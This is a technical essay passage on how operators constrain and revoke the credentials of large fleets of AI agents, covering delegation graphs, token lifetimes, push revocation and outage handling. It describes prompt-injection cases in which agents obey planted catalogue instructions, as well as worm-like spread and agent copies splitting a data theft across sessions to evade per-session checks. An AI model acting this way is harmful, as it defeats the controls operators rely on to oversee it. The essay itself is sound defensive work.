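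Muruaga tested the design on public collections of simulated attacks. In 544 attempts to steal data, the success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but it rose to 39.9% when Muruaga removed one pair from the list. In another test, which inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, the success rate fell from between 75% and 100% to 0%. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the protection lowered the agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approval for risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions.

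The design gives little protection against harm that takes only one permitted action. In the tests, 60.4% of 510 attempts to cause direct harm still succeeded for this reason. The order for 10,000 valves would be such a case, since the agent may order valves and only the quantity is wrong. All the tests were simulations, Muruaga designed the attacks meant to defeat the system, and no computer has checked the proofs.

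For a fleet, the most important gap is that the gateway keeps a separate record for each session, as Muruaga acknowledges. Copy 217 could read confidential prices in one session and save them in a shared file. In another session, copy 218 could email that file to an outsider, and neither session's record would contain a forbidden pair. The Coalition for Secure AI includes this in its list of threats, describing it as agents that together do what neither could do alone.

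A single record for the whole fleet would catch the theft, but it would also block legitimate work, because once any copy had read a confidential price, no copy could email a supplier. A more precise check would follow the data itself. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that label data and apply restrictions wherever it goes. One of them, GAAP, also keeps a record across tasks of what an agent has disclosed. A single fleet record would also have to put 500 actions a second from three clouds in order. Each of Muruaga's checks took about 0.05 milliseconds on an idle laptop processor, so the computation would be fast enough. But that figure excludes network time, and every action would have to wait for a reply from one place, as with a central budget counter.

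### What a grant to a fleet should state

If the buyer approves "place orders" for an agent on an ordinary consent screen, she does not learn whether one copy or 1,000 will use her approval, which companies' data centres the copies will run in, or how long they will run.

South proposes that users or administrators set limits in advance, including budgets and maximum rates of calls, so that nobody has to approve each action. A grant to a fleet could also limit the number and location of the copies. For the valve buyer, whose product line receives one-twentieth of the daily budget, it might look like this:

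| Term | Valve buyer's grant | Where the check takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Buy valves from approved suppliers | Gateway |
| Copies | At most 50 at once, including sub-agents | Issuer |
| Location | Clouds A and B | Issuer, using attestation |
| Period | Until 18:00 on Friday, including refreshes | Issuer |
| Spending | $100 an order and $500 a day for all copies together | Shared counter |
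| Delegation | One further step | Issuer |
| Larger orders | Approval from a person other than the valve buyer | Gateway |

An administrator could set most of these terms, so the buyer would only have to confirm the few she can judge. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a token describe permitted operations in detail and could carry such terms. The terms must also stay intact each time they are converted from one system to another. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. If the issuer turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail service cannot enforce the original limits.

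The limit on copies is the hardest to enforce, because an issuer counts credentials rather than running copies. If an agent forks inside one process, or several copies start from a snapshot that already contains a credential, the issuer counts them as one. The issuer overcounts when copies finish before their credentials expire. Suppose each valve order gets a new copy, which runs for ten minutes with a one-hour token. With a limit of 50 copies at a time, the fleet could handle 300 orders an hour, but the issuer would refuse the 51st copy until the first token expired, so the fleet would handle only 50. Ten-minute tokens would solve this. A copy could also return its token when it finished, but a copy that crashed would still be counted until its token expired.

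## What exactly should be revoked

Copy 217 has ordered 10,000 valves instead of 100, and the manufacturer wants to prevent another such order. It could revoke anything from the one token the copy used to the access of all 1,000 copies. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), which describes a method for withdrawing delegations between agents, defines the two possible errors. Under-revocation is a security failure in which an agent keeps access it should have lost. Over-revocation interrupts legitimate work by taking access from an agent that should have kept it.

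### Eight possible targets

| Target | Event that calls for it | What it can miss | What it can stop needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | The token appears in a public log | Other credentials obtained with it | Very little, since the holder can get a new token |
| One key | Somebody steals the key | Sessions already opened with it elsewhere | Every copy that shares the key |
| One copy | An intruder takes over the process | Sub-agents that the copy started | The copy's other tasks |
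| One task | The buyer cancels the order | A fault in the copy that will affect its next order | Sound parts of the same task |
| The deployment | Somebody puts a wrong instruction in the configuration | Other deployments with the same instruction | Every copy, if the fault was in only one |
| A model version | An update makes the model unreliable | Faults in instructions or tools | Deployments that the fault does not affect |
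| One delegation | Copy 217 no longer needs copy 301's help | Copy 301's permissions from other parties | Agents further down that have another grant |
| Everything from one authorising party | The employer dismisses the valve buyer | Agents she misled that work under other people's grants | Agents she shared with other buyers |

Revoking a token is the easiest option and often the least useful. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the token may already have been used to get another token, or to start a job that never checks the first one again. An intruder who controls copy 217 can also use it to request a replacement, so the issuer has to stop issuing tokens to that copy.

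Sometimes the agents that need to be stopped share no credential. If a catalogue entry contains a planted instruction, the manufacturer needs to stop the copies that read it, and those copies may be running in all three clouds. Chan and colleagues' proposal for AI identifiers allows for such groups, since an incident record could apply to one instance, to all instances whose instructions have some harmful property, to one version of a system, or to several versions. The manufacturer would have to identify the affected copies from logs of what each copy read.

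If the fault is in the model, the invoice checker might have to stop along with the purchasing agent, because agents with different prompts may still share their model family's weaknesses (*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, 2026).

The manufacturer would then probably go back to an earlier version, which can undo an earlier revocation. Suppose it revoked version 1's grant in March and restores version 1 in June. The files are identical, so a system that recognises versions by a hash of their files would match the restored version with the old grant. Like a copy restored from a snapshot, the restored version needs a new identifier and a fresh check of its grant, as *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes. Anything the old version spent still counts against the budget. The paper's protocol is for agents that rewrite their own code, but an ordinary rollback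 has the same problem.

### Whether a revocation spreads

Suppose the valve buyer lets copy 217 read the supplier's price list, and copy 217 passes this permission to copy 301. If the buyer later revokes copy 217's permission, the system needs a rule for copy 301. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified such rules by three choices:

- Propagation: a local revocation affects only copy 217, while a global one also affects agents that got the permission from it.
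- Dominance: a weak revocation leaves copy 217 any permission it has from other parties. A strong one also removes permissions from parties whose own authority depends on the revoker.
- Resilience: a deletion removes the grant, and somebody else may grant the permission again. A negative revocation is a standing prohibition, which overrides new grants until somebody lifts it.

With two options for each choice, there are eight kinds of revocation. Cramer and Casini explain in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* that the right kind depends on the reason for revoking. It makes sense to keep the permissions an employee gave to others when she moves to another position, but to delete them when she has abused her rights. If the valve buyer changes jobs, her 50 copies should keep working, under grants that now come directly from someone above her. If she approved fraudulent orders, the revocation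 should be global.

Resilience matters more for a fleet than for a workforce because a scheduler replaces copies automatically. If the manufacturer deletes copy 217's grant, the scheduler may start a replacement seconds later, and the issuer may give it the same permissions. A prohibition on the task or the deployment would also cover the replacement.

Cramer and Casini also found flaws in the original definitions, including some that depend on timing. Suppose A has given a permission to both B and C, and B is about to give C the same permission when A makes a strong global deletion against B. C loses access if B acts first but keeps it if A does. The order should make no difference, because A's own grant to C is the same in both cases. Copies that delegate to one another every few seconds could run into this problem often.

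### How VERA finds the agents that lose access

VERA treats delegations as a graph. Each agent is a node, and each grant is an arrow from the party that gives a permission to the party that receives it. The giver's operator signs the grant. The graph's roots are parties whose authority the relying services have agreed to accept. An agent has a permission as long as at least one path of valid grants leads from a root to the agent.

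Let reach(*G*) be the set of nodes in graph *G* that have such a path. If somebody revokes a set of grants *R*, the agents that should lose access are

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *R*),

meaning those that had a path before and have none afterwards. In Hagström and colleagues' terms this is a global, weak revocation. It spreads downwards but respects grants from other parties.

For example, suppose six grants all concern permission to read the supplier's price list, and the two buyers are the roots:

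1. The valve buyer to copy 217
2. The paint buyer to copy 640
3. Copy 217 to copy 301, which compares prices
4. Copy 640 to copy 301
5. Copy 301 to a forecasting agent, which the manufacturer runs
6. Copy 217 to a translation agent, which an outside company runs

If the valve buyer revokes grant 1, no path leads from her to any agent. The paint buyer still has a path through copy 640 and then copy 301 to the forecasting agent. Only copy 217 and the translation agent have lost every path, so only they should lose access.

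Two simpler methods stop different sets of agents. A tree cascade stops the recipient of the revoked grant and everything below it. A cascade limited to one domain does the same but cannot reach agents that another company runs.

| Revoked grants | Should lose access | Tree cascade stops | Cascade within the manufacturer's domain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217, translation agent | 217, 301, forecasting agent, translation agent | 217, 301, forecasting agent |
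| 3 | None | 301, forecasting agent | 301, forecasting agent |
| 4 | None | 301, forecasting agent | 301, forecasting agent |
| 3 and 4 | 301, forecasting agent | 301, forecasting agent | 301, forecasting agent |

Copy 301 should keep running after grant 3 is revoked because the paint buyer approved its work independently. The valve buyer has no authority over that approval, and stopping copy 301 would interrupt paint orders that nobody had questioned.

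The last row shows why a system has to remove all simultaneously revoked grants from the graph before it looks for paths. Revoking grant 3 or grant 4 alone does not end any access, because the other grant remains. If the system calculated each revocation separately against the original graph and combined the results, copy 301 would keep its access despite having no valid grant.

A list of current permissions isn't enough for this calculation. Copy 301 would be on the list with or without grant 4, but it keeps its access after losing grant 3 only if grant 4 exists. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that with *N* agents there can be at least 2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2) records that show the same agents currently able to reach each other but differ after some later revocation. Distinguishing them takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 bits, or about 62 kilobytes for 1,000 agents and one permission.

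Storage is therefore no obstacle, but an ordinary program, rather than the language model, should keep the record and make the decision. Choi and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 16 pairs of cases that had the same current permissions but required opposite decisions. Given only a short extract of the events, each model got both cases right in at most two pairs. When a trusted program also supplied the correct decision, each model got both cases right in 15 or 16 pairs.

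### What VERA's evaluation found

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single grant. The tree cascade stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and the cascade within one domain did so in 49.0%. VERA was always right because its own formula defined the correct answer, so the useful finding is how often the simpler methods differ from it.

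How often they would differ in practice is less certain, because Liu and colleagues chose the workflows. The researchers also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. The method suited the 18 graphs without loops, and in these the tree cascade gave a different answer for 54.9% of the arrows. But the arrows represented the flow of control in the code, and a program can hand over work without granting a permission. The researchers tested simultaneous revocations on random graphs, where combining the results of single revocations missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

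VERA also lets a relying service check the result without asking a central server. The service receives a list of the agents that lose access and, for every other agent on a signed roster, a surviving path of signed grants. Each agent's operator also signs a complete list of the grants the agent has accepted, so nobody can make an agent appear disconnected by omitting a grant. For 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signatures took about half a second. A service does this once for each revocation, not at every tool call.

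The method assumes that one valid path is enough. This would be wrong for an order that needs two approvals, since withdrawing either one should end the permission. VERA also depends on operators to sign truthful records and does not cover how a revocation reaches the services that must apply it.

An agent with a valid second path may still be unsafe. If copy 217 passed its planted instruction to copy 301, the paint buyer's grant would keep copy 301 running with that instruction in its context, so the manufacturer would have to revoke copy 301 itself. Even if nothing is wrong with copy 301, it may still be working on a request from copy 217. In their paper on long-running agents, Zhu and Wang argue that a shared agent may continue such work only if the system explicitly transfers that work to a grant that is sufficient without the revoked one. Otherwise the work would continue under the valve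 buyer's revoked authority while appearing to be authorised by the paint buyer.

### Whether one faulty copy should stop the fleet

None of this determines what to do about the other 999 copies, whose grants are all valid. The argument for revoking them too has three steps:

1. All copies of the deployment have the same model weights and configuration.
2. The fault that caused the valve order lies in something they share.
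3. Every copy therefore has the fault, and all should lose access.

The first step is true almost by definition, but an update may have reached cloud A and not cloud C. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, faced this problem when it recalled 3,791 of its driving systems in 2026. According to its report to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, it used information about the software on each vehicle to decide which to include. It had this information because it owned every vehicle that might be affected.

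The second step is the weak one. The best evidence for it comes from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Joint failure was significantly less common when the second agent used a different model, so the shared model was part of the cause. However, both agents worked on the same task. The result suggests that a second copy given the valve order might also get it wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about a copy that is ordering paint.

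The main objection is that the fault may have come from copy 217's input, such as the planted catalogue entry. Every copy may be susceptible to such text, but only copies that read it can act on it, and even they may not. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on matched tasks with and without various hazards, and agents followed a planted instruction in 11.1% of the runs that contained one. This average doesn't show whether a few models followed the instructions often or most did so occasionally.

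Copies can also share an input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) lists corrupted search indexes, shared monitoring data and common tools as causes of failure outside the model that can affect many agents at once. If all 50 valve copies use the same catalogue and one entry is corrupted, the manufacturer should block that entry as well as the copies that have read it. The worst case is a worm, a text that makes each agent that reads it pass it on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that if agents have a separate channel, services could then close it while people keep using theirs.

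The third step follows if the second is true, though a copy can have a fault without causing harm. The report to NHTSA on a second Waymo recall, of 3,871 systems, estimated that 100% had the defect, but this is not an estimate of how many would crash.

Aviation has a rule for the same decision. According to its page *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the US Federal Aviation Administration issues an order for a product when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. "Likely" suggests a fairly high probability, but a much lower one may be enough for the purchasing fleet.

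### How probable a shared fault has to be

Suppose stopping a sound copy costs $50 in lost work, and leaving a faulty copy running costs $2,000. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is shared, in which case all the other copies have it. For each of them, the expected cost of revocation is 50(1 − *p*) and the expected cost of doing nothing is 2,000*p*. Revocation is cheaper when

*p* > 50 / 2,050,

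which is about 2.4%. The number of copies does not affect the threshold, but it does affect the stakes. If *p* is 10%, revoking the other 999 copies has an expected cost of about $45,000, and leaving them running about $200,000.

The manufacturer can use the same threshold to decide which groups of copies within the fleet to revoke. It should revoke a copy that has read the planted entry and has an 11.1% chance of obeying it. The true chance is probably higher, since copy 217 has just obeyed the same text. A copy with only a 1% chance of having read the entry has an overall risk of about 0.1%, which is too low to justify revoking it.

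The calculation leaves out services that depend on the fleet. Stopping one copy costs $50 because the others take over its orders, but if the whole fleet stops, no copies are left to take them over. If a factory then runs out of parts and loses $500,000, the threshold rises to about 27%. Stopping a copy mid-order can also leave work that somebody has to sort out. However, a company that could not survive a $2 million loss might reasonably revoke at less than 2.4%.

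A low threshold also creates a way to attack the manufacturer. If one bad order is enough to stop 1,000 copies, anyone who can plant a single instruction in a catalogue can shut down the manufacturer's purchasing.

### Revoking in stages

The manufacturer can remove only a copy's most dangerous permission, rather than stop the copy or leave it alone. Suppose it blocks unusually large orders for every copy in the fleet. This costs $5 for each sound copy and reduces the loss a faulty copy causes from $2,000 to $200.

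| Probability that the fault is shared | Leave the copy running | Block large orders | Revoke all access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.00 | $5.20 | $49.95 |
| 10% | $200.00 | $24.50 | $45.00 |
| 30% | $600.00 | $63.50 | $35.00 |

With these figures, blocking large orders has the lowest expected cost when the probability is between about 0.3% and 18%. Having this option raises the threshold for revoking all access from 2.4% to 18%, because it provides most of the benefit at a lower cost.

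Waymo took a similar approach in its first recall. NHTSA (2026) describes the defect as software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. While it worked on a permanent repair, Waymo restricted the weather in which its cars could drive and updated its maps, rather than taking its whole fleet off the road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo added these restrictions on the day of the incident, and that every affected vehicle had the update by 20 April, four days before the recall began.

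The manufacturer could begin by revoking copy 217 and blocking large orders from all the others. It would then revoke the copies that had read the same catalogue entry. Meanwhile, engineers could repeat the valve order in new copies that cannot place real orders, giving some the original catalogue and others a clean one. If the mistake occurs only with the original catalogue, the manufacturer can block the entry and restore full access to the copies that never read it. If it also occurs with the clean catalogue, the fault is probably in the model or the configuration, and the manufacturer should revoke access for the whole deployment.

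A few successful tests would not be enough to clear the fleet. To be 95% confident that copies make this mistake in fewer than 2.4% of orders, the engineers would need 122 test orders without a failure. If each order takes ten minutes, 122 fresh copies working at the same time could complete them all in ten minutes.

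## How long copies keep access after a revocation

Suppose the test orders also go wrong with the clean catalogue, and at noon the manufacturer decides to revoke access for the whole purchasing deployment. At first, only its own issuer has a record of this. The supplier and the manufacturer's services in three clouds will accept the copies' tokens until the tokens expire or word of the revocation reaches them. Several methods can shorten this revocation window, and they differ in how much traffic they create and in what happens when part of the network is down.

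### Letting tokens expire

The manufacturer can have its issuer stop renewing tokens and then wait. This works with any relying service that checks expiry times, and nobody has to contact the supplier. Let *N* be the number of copies, *r* the calls each one makes per second, and *L* the token lifetime in seconds. If expiry times fall evenly across that lifetime, the average token has half its life left when renewal stops, so the number of calls the fleet can still make is

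*N* × *r* × *L*/2.

One-hour tokens have an average of 1,800 seconds left when access is revoked. In that time, 1,000 copies making 0.5 calls per second each can make 900,000 calls. With five-minute tokens, they can make 75,000. An order takes about 300 calls, so the fleet could complete roughly 3,000 orders with one-hour tokens and 250 with five-minute tokens. By comparison, a dismissed human buyer with a one-hour token has half an hour left on average, and makes 180 requests in that time if she clicks once every ten seconds.

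Shorter token lifetimes require more renewals, but the request rate stays low. The fleet sends *N*/*L* renewal requests a second, which is 0.28 with one-hour tokens and 3.3 with five-minute tokens.

The real number of calls is usually higher than the formula gives, because programs renew their tokens early. If the copies renew two minutes before expiry, as Anthropic's client software does, a five-minute token always has between two and five minutes left, and the fleet makes 105,000 calls after the revocation instead of 75,000. Relying services also allow for differences between clocks. A two-minute allowance adds 60,000 calls whatever the token lifetime, which hardly matters for one-hour tokens but adds 80% to the 75,000 calls for five-minute tokens.

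Tokens may also expire at close to the same time. If the scheduler starts all 1,000 copies at 10:00 with one-hour tokens, the copies can still make 1.77 million calls after a revocation at 10:01, and 30,000 after one at 10:59. They will also request new tokens almost simultaneously. The issuer can avoid both problems by randomly varying the first tokens' lifetimes.

### Looking up every token

If a service checks with the issuer on every call, revocation takes effect almost at once, but the issuer has to handle 500 requests a second. If the service stores each reply for 30 seconds, the issuer handles only about 33 requests a second, but after a revocation the fleet makes an average of 7,500 calls before losing access.

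A stored reply behaves like a token with a very short life, so the same trade-off applies to both. If *T* is the time between renewals or lookups, the load multiplied by the number of calls after revocation is

(*N*/*T*) × (*N* × *r* × *T*/2) = *N*² × *r*/2,

which is 250,000 for this fleet whatever the value of *T*. Halving the number of calls therefore doubles the load. Doubling the number of copies multiplies the product by four, because there are twice as many tokens to check and twice as many copies making calls.

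Storing replies saves less when a service has many gateways. If the supplier rotates each copy's calls among eight gateways that don't share their stored replies, each gateway receives a given token once every 16 seconds, so a reply stored for ten seconds would expire before it could be reused.

Richer also requires the issuer to authenticate every service that sends lookups, because an attacker could otherwise use lookups to test guessed tokens. Every supplier the fleet orders from therefore needs its own credential at the manufacturer's issuer. Microsoft's Entra ID does not offer lookups. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by the security company ERNW, Microsoft thinks an extra request for every call would add too much overhead.

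### Revoking at the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that a program sends to give up a token, for instance when a user logs out or uninstalls an application. The program sends the token to the issuer and authenticates itself, and the issuer checks that it issued the token to that program. Issuers must support revoking refresh tokens and should support revoking access tokens.

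The manufacturer can only submit a token for revocation if it has that token. A broker that holds the credentials for all 1,000 copies could submit their tokens within seconds. If the copies hold their own tokens, the manufacturer depends on each copy to return its token, and an intruder in control of copy 217 will not return it. A success reply from the issuer doesn't confirm that a token was revoked, because the issuer sends the same reply when it doesn't recognise the string it received. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the broker must assume that the token still works.

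After this kind of revocation, a supplier that checks only signatures will keep accepting the access token until it expires. Even when a provider checks its own records, the change takes time to reach all its servers. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon measured this delay in ten trials for the security company Aikido. Deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, because some servers had received the change and others had not.

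A program that retries after a refusal may therefore succeed by reaching a different server. Leon sent only three to five requests a second and could not say whether a higher rate would have extended the delay. The purchasing fleet sends at least 100 times as many. Google's scale does not require such delays, since its service account keys stopped working in about 5 seconds and a newer type of Gemini key in about a minute. Google closed Leon's report without a fix.

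*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a revocation request that identifies the user, so the sender does not need the tokens. An employer's login server could send it to every outside issuer that has given the user tokens. Each issuer must then revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require the user to log in again before issuing new ones. Revoking access tokens is optional, because an issuer may be unable to do so when services check only the tokens' signatures.

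If all the purchasing copies share one subject, a single request to each issuer would cover them. But Parecki designed the procedure for people, and having to log in again stops a dismissed buyer. A copy can authenticate again automatically within seconds, so the manufacturer also has to disable the copies' identity.

### How web browsers stopped checking for revocation

Web browsers had this problem long before AI agents did. A web certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a website. As with a signed token, the signature stays valid even if the authority later revokes the certificate, perhaps because somebody stole the key.

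Certificate authorities first published lists of revoked certificates, which became large and slow to download. They then let browsers check individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). These checks delayed page loading, revealed to the authority which sites a person visited, and failed whenever the authority's server was down. Browser makers did not want these outages to block legitimate websites, so most browsers accepted the certificate if they received no answer.

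That made the check useless against the attacker it was meant to stop. An attacker generally has to intercept the victim's connection to use a stolen certificate, and can then block the lookup too. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared such checks to a seat belt that breaks in a crash. Chrome stopped making the lookups by default and instead received a short list of important revocations from Google.

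The industry has since relied more on expiry. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026. The forum's rules do not require authorities to revoke certificates that last seven days or less.

A supplier that looks up tokens is similarly tempted to accept them when the issuer doesn't answer. Fleets need credentials with much shorter lifetimes than websites do, because the purchasing copies would make about 300 million calls in seven days. But the manufacturer can require the supplier by contract to perform its checks, which a website cannot do with its visitors' browsers.

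### Published status lists

With a status list, the issuer publishes the state of many tokens in one file. An early proposal of this kind for OAuth, mentioned by Insinuator, expired without becoming a standard. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a newer format, which the IETF has approved and is preparing to publish.

Each token contains the address of the list and a position in it. The relying service downloads the signed list, stores it, and checks the bit at the token's position locally. The list uses one bit per token, so the fleet's 1,000 current tokens take up 125 bytes, and a million would take up 125 kilobytes before compression.

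The load on the issuer depends on how many services download the revocation list and how often, not on the number of copies. If 40 gateways fetch it once a minute, the issuer receives 0.67 requests a second. The fleet makes an average of 15,000 calls after a revocation, because gateways take an average of 30 seconds to fetch the new list. For a large fleet, this puts much less load on the issuer than individual lookups, which would need about 17 requests a second for the same delay. The issuer also can't tell from the downloads which tokens a service has received.

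### Pushing the revocation to services

A relying service could avoid regular queries if the issuer notified it of changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation sends signed security events to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as the end of a session. A service that receives such an event refuses the tokens it covers, even though they are correctly signed and have not expired. It can delete its record of the event once the last of these tokens has expired. If the tokens identify the deployment, one event can cover all 1,000 copies.

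If a revocation event reaches every gateway in five seconds, the copies make 2,500 calls, or about eight orders, before losing access. If it misses the gateways that serve 100 of the copies, those copies continue until their one-hour tokens expire and together make 90,000 calls on average. The other 900 make 2,250 calls in the first five seconds, so the total is about 92,000. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) blocked the receiving system's connection to the gateways behind it and found that such failures can happen even after that system confirms delivery. A gateway that receives no event cannot distinguish a lost message from no revocation.

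Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, the channel through which Entra ID notifies certain services, is based on CAEP. It works as follows:

1. A program requests a token from Entra ID and states that it can handle an early refusal.
2. An administrator disables the account, and Entra ID notifies the services that support the system.
3. The program presents its token, and the service refuses it and returns a challenge.
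4. The program takes the challenge to Entra ID, which checks the account again before it issues another token.

ERNW's researchers found support in 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens they could read. They then measured how long an old token kept working at the four services for which Microsoft documents support. SharePoint and Teams usually refused it within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes. These figures are rough because the researchers measured each combination of service and event three times and checked every ten seconds.

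Restrictions on network location took effect immediately in every measurement. The service already has the list of permitted addresses and can check each request's address against it, so it doesn't need to wait for a message. The manufacturer could use a similar rule to limit where copies may work, but not to cut off a faulty copy at a permitted address.

Support for unattended software is narrower. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the system covers only requests to Microsoft Graph. It does not cover managed identities, which Microsoft's cloud maintains for the programs it runs. Outside companies also cannot add support to their own services, according to Insinuator, so the supplier could not use the system for its ordering service.

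A program also has to request the kind of token that services can refuse before it expires. A thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token instead, unless the refresh token only works on the original device. The researchers found that Microsoft's own programs often requested ordinary tokens too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) suggests that they did this for compatibility with older software and argues that they should now request revocable tokens whenever they can.

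The revocable tokens can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events now end access when necessary, but that works only if the events arrive. If 100 copies had 28-hour tokens and their gateways missed the event, the tokens would have 14 hours left on average, and the copies could together make 2.5 million calls. In ERNW's tests, only 7 of the 33 services issued tokens with the longer lifetime.

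### Refusing sessions that began before a given time

Copies that enter AWS from another cloud receive temporary credentials. These remain valid until they expire, but AWS checks what they permit on every request, so a customer can make them useless by denying every action. Two AWS documents seem to disagree about whether the credentials can be revoked. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that nobody can revoke them once AWS has issued them, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that customers can, but must also change the permissions of the user or role.

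AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds a rule to a role, refusing all requests from sessions that began before a certain time. AWS sets this time about 30 seconds in the future, because the rule takes a while to reach all its servers and a copy could start a new session in the meantime. The rule does not list individual sessions, so it is equally short for one copy and for 500.

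The rule stops every session under the role, including those of copies that have done nothing wrong. Those copies can regain access by starting new sessions, but some software caches its credentials and keeps using them after AWS has begun to refuse them. AWS's own command-line tool does this until somebody clears its cache or the credentials expire. The manufacturer may be able to revoke only copy 217's access, since AWS also describes policies that revoke the sessions of particular users on a shared role. This would work only if copy 217's session included an identifier unique to that copy.

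Faulty copies can also regain access, because the rule doesn't affect sessions that begin more than about 30 seconds after the manufacturer presses the button. The manufacturer should therefore block new sessions before denying the old ones. If it pressed the button at 12:00 but didn't block new sessions until 12:05, a copy could start a session at 12:04 and keep it until 13:04.

### When a data centre cannot reach the issuer

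Revocation is harder when the network fails. The table compares the methods for the whole fleet and shows what would happen in cloud C if it lost its connection to the manufacturer's issuer. Cloud C has 200 copies and a gateway to the stock records they use. Every row except the one on five-minute tokens assumes one-hour tokens, which by themselves require 0.28 renewals a second.

| Method | Requests to the issuer per second | Average calls after revocation | Effect of the lost connection in cloud C |
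|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 0.28 | 900,000 | Copies lose access over the next hour |
| Five-minute tokens | 3.3 | 75,000 | Copies lose access within five minutes |
| Lookup on every call | 500 | Almost none | The gateway cannot check any token |
| Lookup, replies stored for 30 seconds | 33 | 7,500 | The gateway cannot check any token after 30 seconds |
| Status list, 40 gateways, fetched every minute | 0.67 | 15,000 | The gateway has an old list |
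| Push that arrives in five seconds | None beyond renewal | 2,500 | The gateway does not learn of revocations |

A gateway that cannot check a token can accept it anyway (failing open), which lets revoked copies keep their access, or refuse it (failing closed), which also blocks copies that are still authorised.

The costs from the earlier fleet decision give a rough comparison. If stopping a sound copy costs $50, refusing all 200 copies costs $10,000. If a faulty copy causes $2,000 of damage, accepting them all (failing open) costs $400,000 if the manufacturer has revoked the fleet during the outage, and nothing if it hasn't. Failing open is cheaper if fewer than one outage in 40 coincides with a revocation.

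For accidental outages that is probably true. But an attacker who has taken over some copies may be able to interrupt the connection on purpose, just as an attacker on the web could block a browser's lookup. The two events would then occur together, so the average frequency of outages would not predict how often they coincide. A gateway that allowed reads but refused orders during an outage would limit the damage, since a revoked copy could look up stock levels but not buy anything.

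AWS customers change permissions through one central system in Virginia, and each region, a separate group of data centres, has a read-only replica that approves or refuses requests. AWS says that a region that loses contact with the central system can in most situations keep authorising requests, and that programs there can obtain new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. A new rule denying old sessions would presumably not reach the region during that time. A hundred revoked copies using such a region could make 4.3 million calls in a day. Copies that enter from another cloud would still need new identity tokens from their home issuer to start new sessions, so the manufacturer could stop them at the issuer.

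Leases are a compromise between failing open and failing closed. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed them in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of shared files. The issuer might let a gateway accept the purchasing fleet's tokens for ten minutes at a time, with the gateway renewing this permission every minute. If the gateway loses its connection to the issuer, it keeps accepting the tokens for at least nine minutes and then refuses them. Sound copies can keep working through a short outage, and revoked copies lose access within ten minutes. The 200 copies in cloud C could make up to 60,000 calls in that time, compared with 360,000 if the gateway accepted newly issued one-hour tokens until they expired.

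The lease also reduces the harm from a lost push message. A gateway that missed the message but can still reach the issuer receives the revocation at its next renewal, 30 seconds later on average. The 100 copies then make 1,500 calls before losing access, instead of 90,000. If 40 gateways each renew one lease for the whole fleet every minute, the issuer receives 0.67 requests a second, however many copies there are.

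The manufacturer can choose different leases for different actions, such as an hour for reading stock records and ten minutes for small orders, and require a lookup before every large order. The gateway has to measure time reliably. If the operator restores a gateway from a snapshot, the gateway should treat its lease as expired, because its clock may not have advanced while it was stopped.

### Whether short lifetimes can replace revocation

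Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. They are right that expiry requires much less infrastructure. It may be the only method available to a supplier that checks only signatures and receives no events.

Someone still has to record at the issuer that a copy should lose access, or the copy will keep renewing its five-minute token. Short lifetimes only remove the need to notify every relying service. Whether that is enough depends on what the copies can do before their tokens expire. An extra 75,000 requests for stock levels may do no harm, but 250 wrong orders could be expensive.

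Much shorter lifetimes would not solve this. Tokens would have to last only ten seconds to match a push that arrives in five, and the fleet would need 100 renewals a second. The issuer could probably handle that, but a service that allows two minutes of clock difference would accept each token for 130 seconds.

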